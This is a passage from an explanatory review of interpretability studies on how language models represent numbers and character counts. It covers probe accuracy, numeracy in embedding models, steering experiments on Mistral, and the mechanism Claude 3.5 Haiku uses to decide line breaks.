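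The researchers also warn that narrow prompts made their probes seem more accurate than they are. On the artificial questions, a probe for Mistral estimated a number's size with a typical error of 2.3 per cent. On numbers in scientific papers, the error was 19 per cent and the R² was 0.51. Among the artificial questions, a probe trained on ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals.

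A probe trained on both decimals and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998, but this doesn't establish that the notations share a scale. If a model represented the size of decimals along one direction and the size of numbers in scientific notation along another, a probe could add the two directions and read both. The poor transfer between notations is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

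Across the seven models, those with more accurate probes in the first three layers also tended to answer more accurately. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that early information is more useful because later layers can still use it. The best probes for scientific notation were near the top of the network, perhaps too late to help with the comparison. Seven models is a small sample, but this explanation fits Cacioli's finding of a stronger effect at an early layer.

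Some larger models did better. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answered without a separate reasoning stage, was right 94.2 per cent of the time, and its smaller version 92.1 per cent. For numbers less than about 7 per cent apart, both scored between 75 and 85 per cent, while the open models scored close to chance. All the open models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how current frontier systems handle such questions.

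### Numbers in sentence embeddings

Search systems often rely on text-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 such models on 1,000 financial questions and 17 variations of them with numbers in other formats. For example, the question might be which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, and the two possible answers are the same sentence with 220 or 180. The answer whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the question's counts as the model's choice. Average accuracy was 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

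A good number line wouldn't help much with this task. On an evenly spaced scale, 220 and 180 are equally far from 200. On a logarithmic scale, 220 is slightly closer, so a model that relied on distance would choose it for both "above 200" and "below 200", and get the second wrong. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that the models were more accurate on "above" questions than on "below" questions. An embedding has to combine the number with the meaning of "above" or "below" to answer both correctly, so low accuracy on this task isn't evidence that the scale is missing.

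Deng and colleagues also report that numbers were easier to decode from the embeddings of five smaller models than from those of six models built on large language models, although the latter were better at choosing answers. They conclude that successful probes don't guarantee good performance. The conclusion may be right, but their figures don't support it. They measured decoding with

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1),

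where n is the number of test sentences and p is the number of entries in each embedding. The formula lowers the score of a probe with many weights, but it works only if n is larger than p + 1. If it is smaller, the denominator is negative and a worse fit produces a higher score. All 13 scores are above 1, which is impossible when the formula is valid.

The highest score, 4.98, came from a model with 384 entries per embedding. If the test set had 300 sentences, that score corresponds to an ordinary R² of about −0.13, which is worse than always guessing the average. Under the same assumption, the average R² is about 0.3 for the five smaller models and 0.8 for the six built on large language models. So the group that chose answers better probably also had embeddings that were easier to decode.

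A more convincing reason for the low accuracy is that the words around the number evidently determine most of the embedding, so the number has little influence on which answer the model chooses. In a separate experiment, the embeddings of neighbouring bare numbers were clearly distinguishable, but when the researchers put the numbers in a long sentence about a shareholder, the cosine similarities were all close to 1. Most of the models also did better when the question was simply which number is above 200.

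### Changing sums and recalled facts

Zhu and colleagues found stronger evidence that Mistral uses its scale when they pushed its hidden states towards larger answers. They took the direction from a probe that predicts the logarithm of the answer and added it to the hidden states in six consecutive layers as Mistral wrote its answer. In layers 14 to 19, this produced a larger number in 73 per cent of cases, far more often than did a random push or a change in the length of the hidden state. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515. The same push produced gibberish in layers 0 to 5 and had no effect in layers 25 to 30.

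The direction influences the answer, but the researchers counted any larger number as a success and didn't check whether the answer changed by the amount the scale predicts. A push that made Mistral favour higher digits or longer numbers would also have counted. When Levy and Geva applied a stricter standard to Llama 3, requiring the exact intended number, such pushes almost never worked.

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) covers comparisons in which a model has to recall the numbers, such as people's birth years. Five directions in the hidden states were enough to predict each property with an R² above 0.8. Changing the hidden states along these directions affected the models' comparisons more than adding random vectors did, though the difference was smaller for latitude. The researchers excluded people and places that the model compared incorrectly, so the results are evidence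 that models, including Mistral 7B Instruct, use such directions when they succeed. The results don't explain the models' mistakes.

### How a model decides where to break a line

The most detailed evidence that models use their scale comes from a study of line length, a quantity the model never receives as a numeral. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. Emails, source code and court rulings often start a new line when the next word would make the current line too long. To predict these breaks, Haiku has to keep track of how many characters the line contains, even though its input doesn't include the length of each token.

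In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including a space and a full stop, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the next word is "tin", which fits, Haiku writes it.

Each token's embedding contains information about the token's length, and several attention heads in the first layer use this to estimate how many characters into the line the current token is. At the start of a line, a head attends only to the previous line break. After a certain number of tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens instead, so the share of attention on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head converts this to characters at about four per token, then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads switch at different points in the line, and their combined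 output gives a better estimate. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

The researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation between these averages, which lie along a twisting curve that resembles a helix. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, but as the counts move apart, their cosine similarity falls below zero and then rises again. The distance between vectors therefore follows numerical difference only over short ranges. The scale also becomes coarser as the count grows. Each of the ten internal features that track the count responds to a limited range, and these ranges are wider for larger counts.

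At each line break, Haiku also measures the line's width by counting the characters since the previous break. It represents these widths along a second curve. The researchers don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit.

**Comparing the count with the width.** An attention head attends to an earlier position when two vectors have a large dot product, one from the current position and one from the earlier position. Each is a hidden state that the head has multiplied by a learned matrix. In certain heads, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version with a single circle, a count i lies at the angle ωi and a width k at the angle ωk. If the head first rotates the count by ωε, the dot product is

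cos(ω(k − i − ε)).

This is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when ε characters remain. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. The result depends only on the difference between the width and the count, so the same head works for lines of 60 or 120 characters. The head subtracts using the same trigonometry as addition by rotation.

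A straight number line wouldn't allow this comparison. With one coordinate for each quantity, a head could only shift and rescale the count and the width and then multiply them. For any given width, the product would rise or fall steadily as the count grew, so it couldn't peak near the end of the line of text.

A single head gives an ambiguous estimate of the room left because its response is similar on either side of its peak. One of Haiku's heads, for example, can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Other heads use different offsets and peak at other distances. Together, the heads place the number of remaining characters on a curve in two dimensions, with the values evenly spaced.

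Near the end of the network, Haiku checks whether the next word fits on the line. It represents the number of characters left and the length of the word in nearly perpendicular directions, so each case is like a point on a graph with room on one axis and word length on the other. A straight boundary then separates the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers derived such a boundary from average hidden states and tested it on real text, where it ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 per cent of the time. The remaining errors come partly from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

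### Evidence that Haiku uses the count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the six directions containing the count from an early layer's hidden states. This made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens. They then changed the count in the aluminium example by subtracting the average vector for 42 and adding the average vector for another count. Changing only the six directions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. They also altered the estimate of the remaining room directly, with similar success.

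The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to disrupt it. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where a model might need to start counting again. When the researchers inserted these characters into the aluminium text without changing the length of the line, some counting heads attended to them as well as to the previous line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the next break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character insertions they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

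This experiment meets the requirements for use better than any of the experiments with numerals. Changing the count changes the prediction in the expected way, and Haiku adapts to every line width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line. But they studied character counts, not written numbers, and Haiku might represent the numeral 42 completely differently.

### Why a failed push doesn't prove disuse

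Gurnee and colleagues first studied line breaking with linear probes and interventions, and made little progress. They didn't yet know that Haiku represents the character count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. The counts lie on a curve, which was also easy to mistake for a straight line because a linear probe can read them with an R² of 0.985.

Pushing a hidden state in a straight line can move it off such a curve. Suppose a network places the numbers 0 to 10 along a semicircle of radius 1, 18 degrees apart, with 5 at the top, and later layers read a number from its angle. The number 8 lies 0.81 units to the right of 5 but also lower down, so pushing the hidden state for 5 to the right by 0.81 units only moves it to the angle for about 7.2. No push to the right, however large, would reach the angle for 10. The network's answers would change less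 than expected even though it uses the scale for all of them. Replacing one centroid with another, as Gurnee and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the hidden state stays close to the curve.

An intervention can also fail because the model has the same information elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues had to change several consecutive layers before Mistral's answers moved reliably, and they suggest that when fewer layers are changed, the others may undo the effect. Cacioli's interventions each changed a single layer, so this kind of repair could have hidden a real contribution.

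Finally, shifting a number's internal representation along the scale can't change answers that a model finds by comparing digits. A test on plain numerals may therefore miss a scale that the model uses for other questions.
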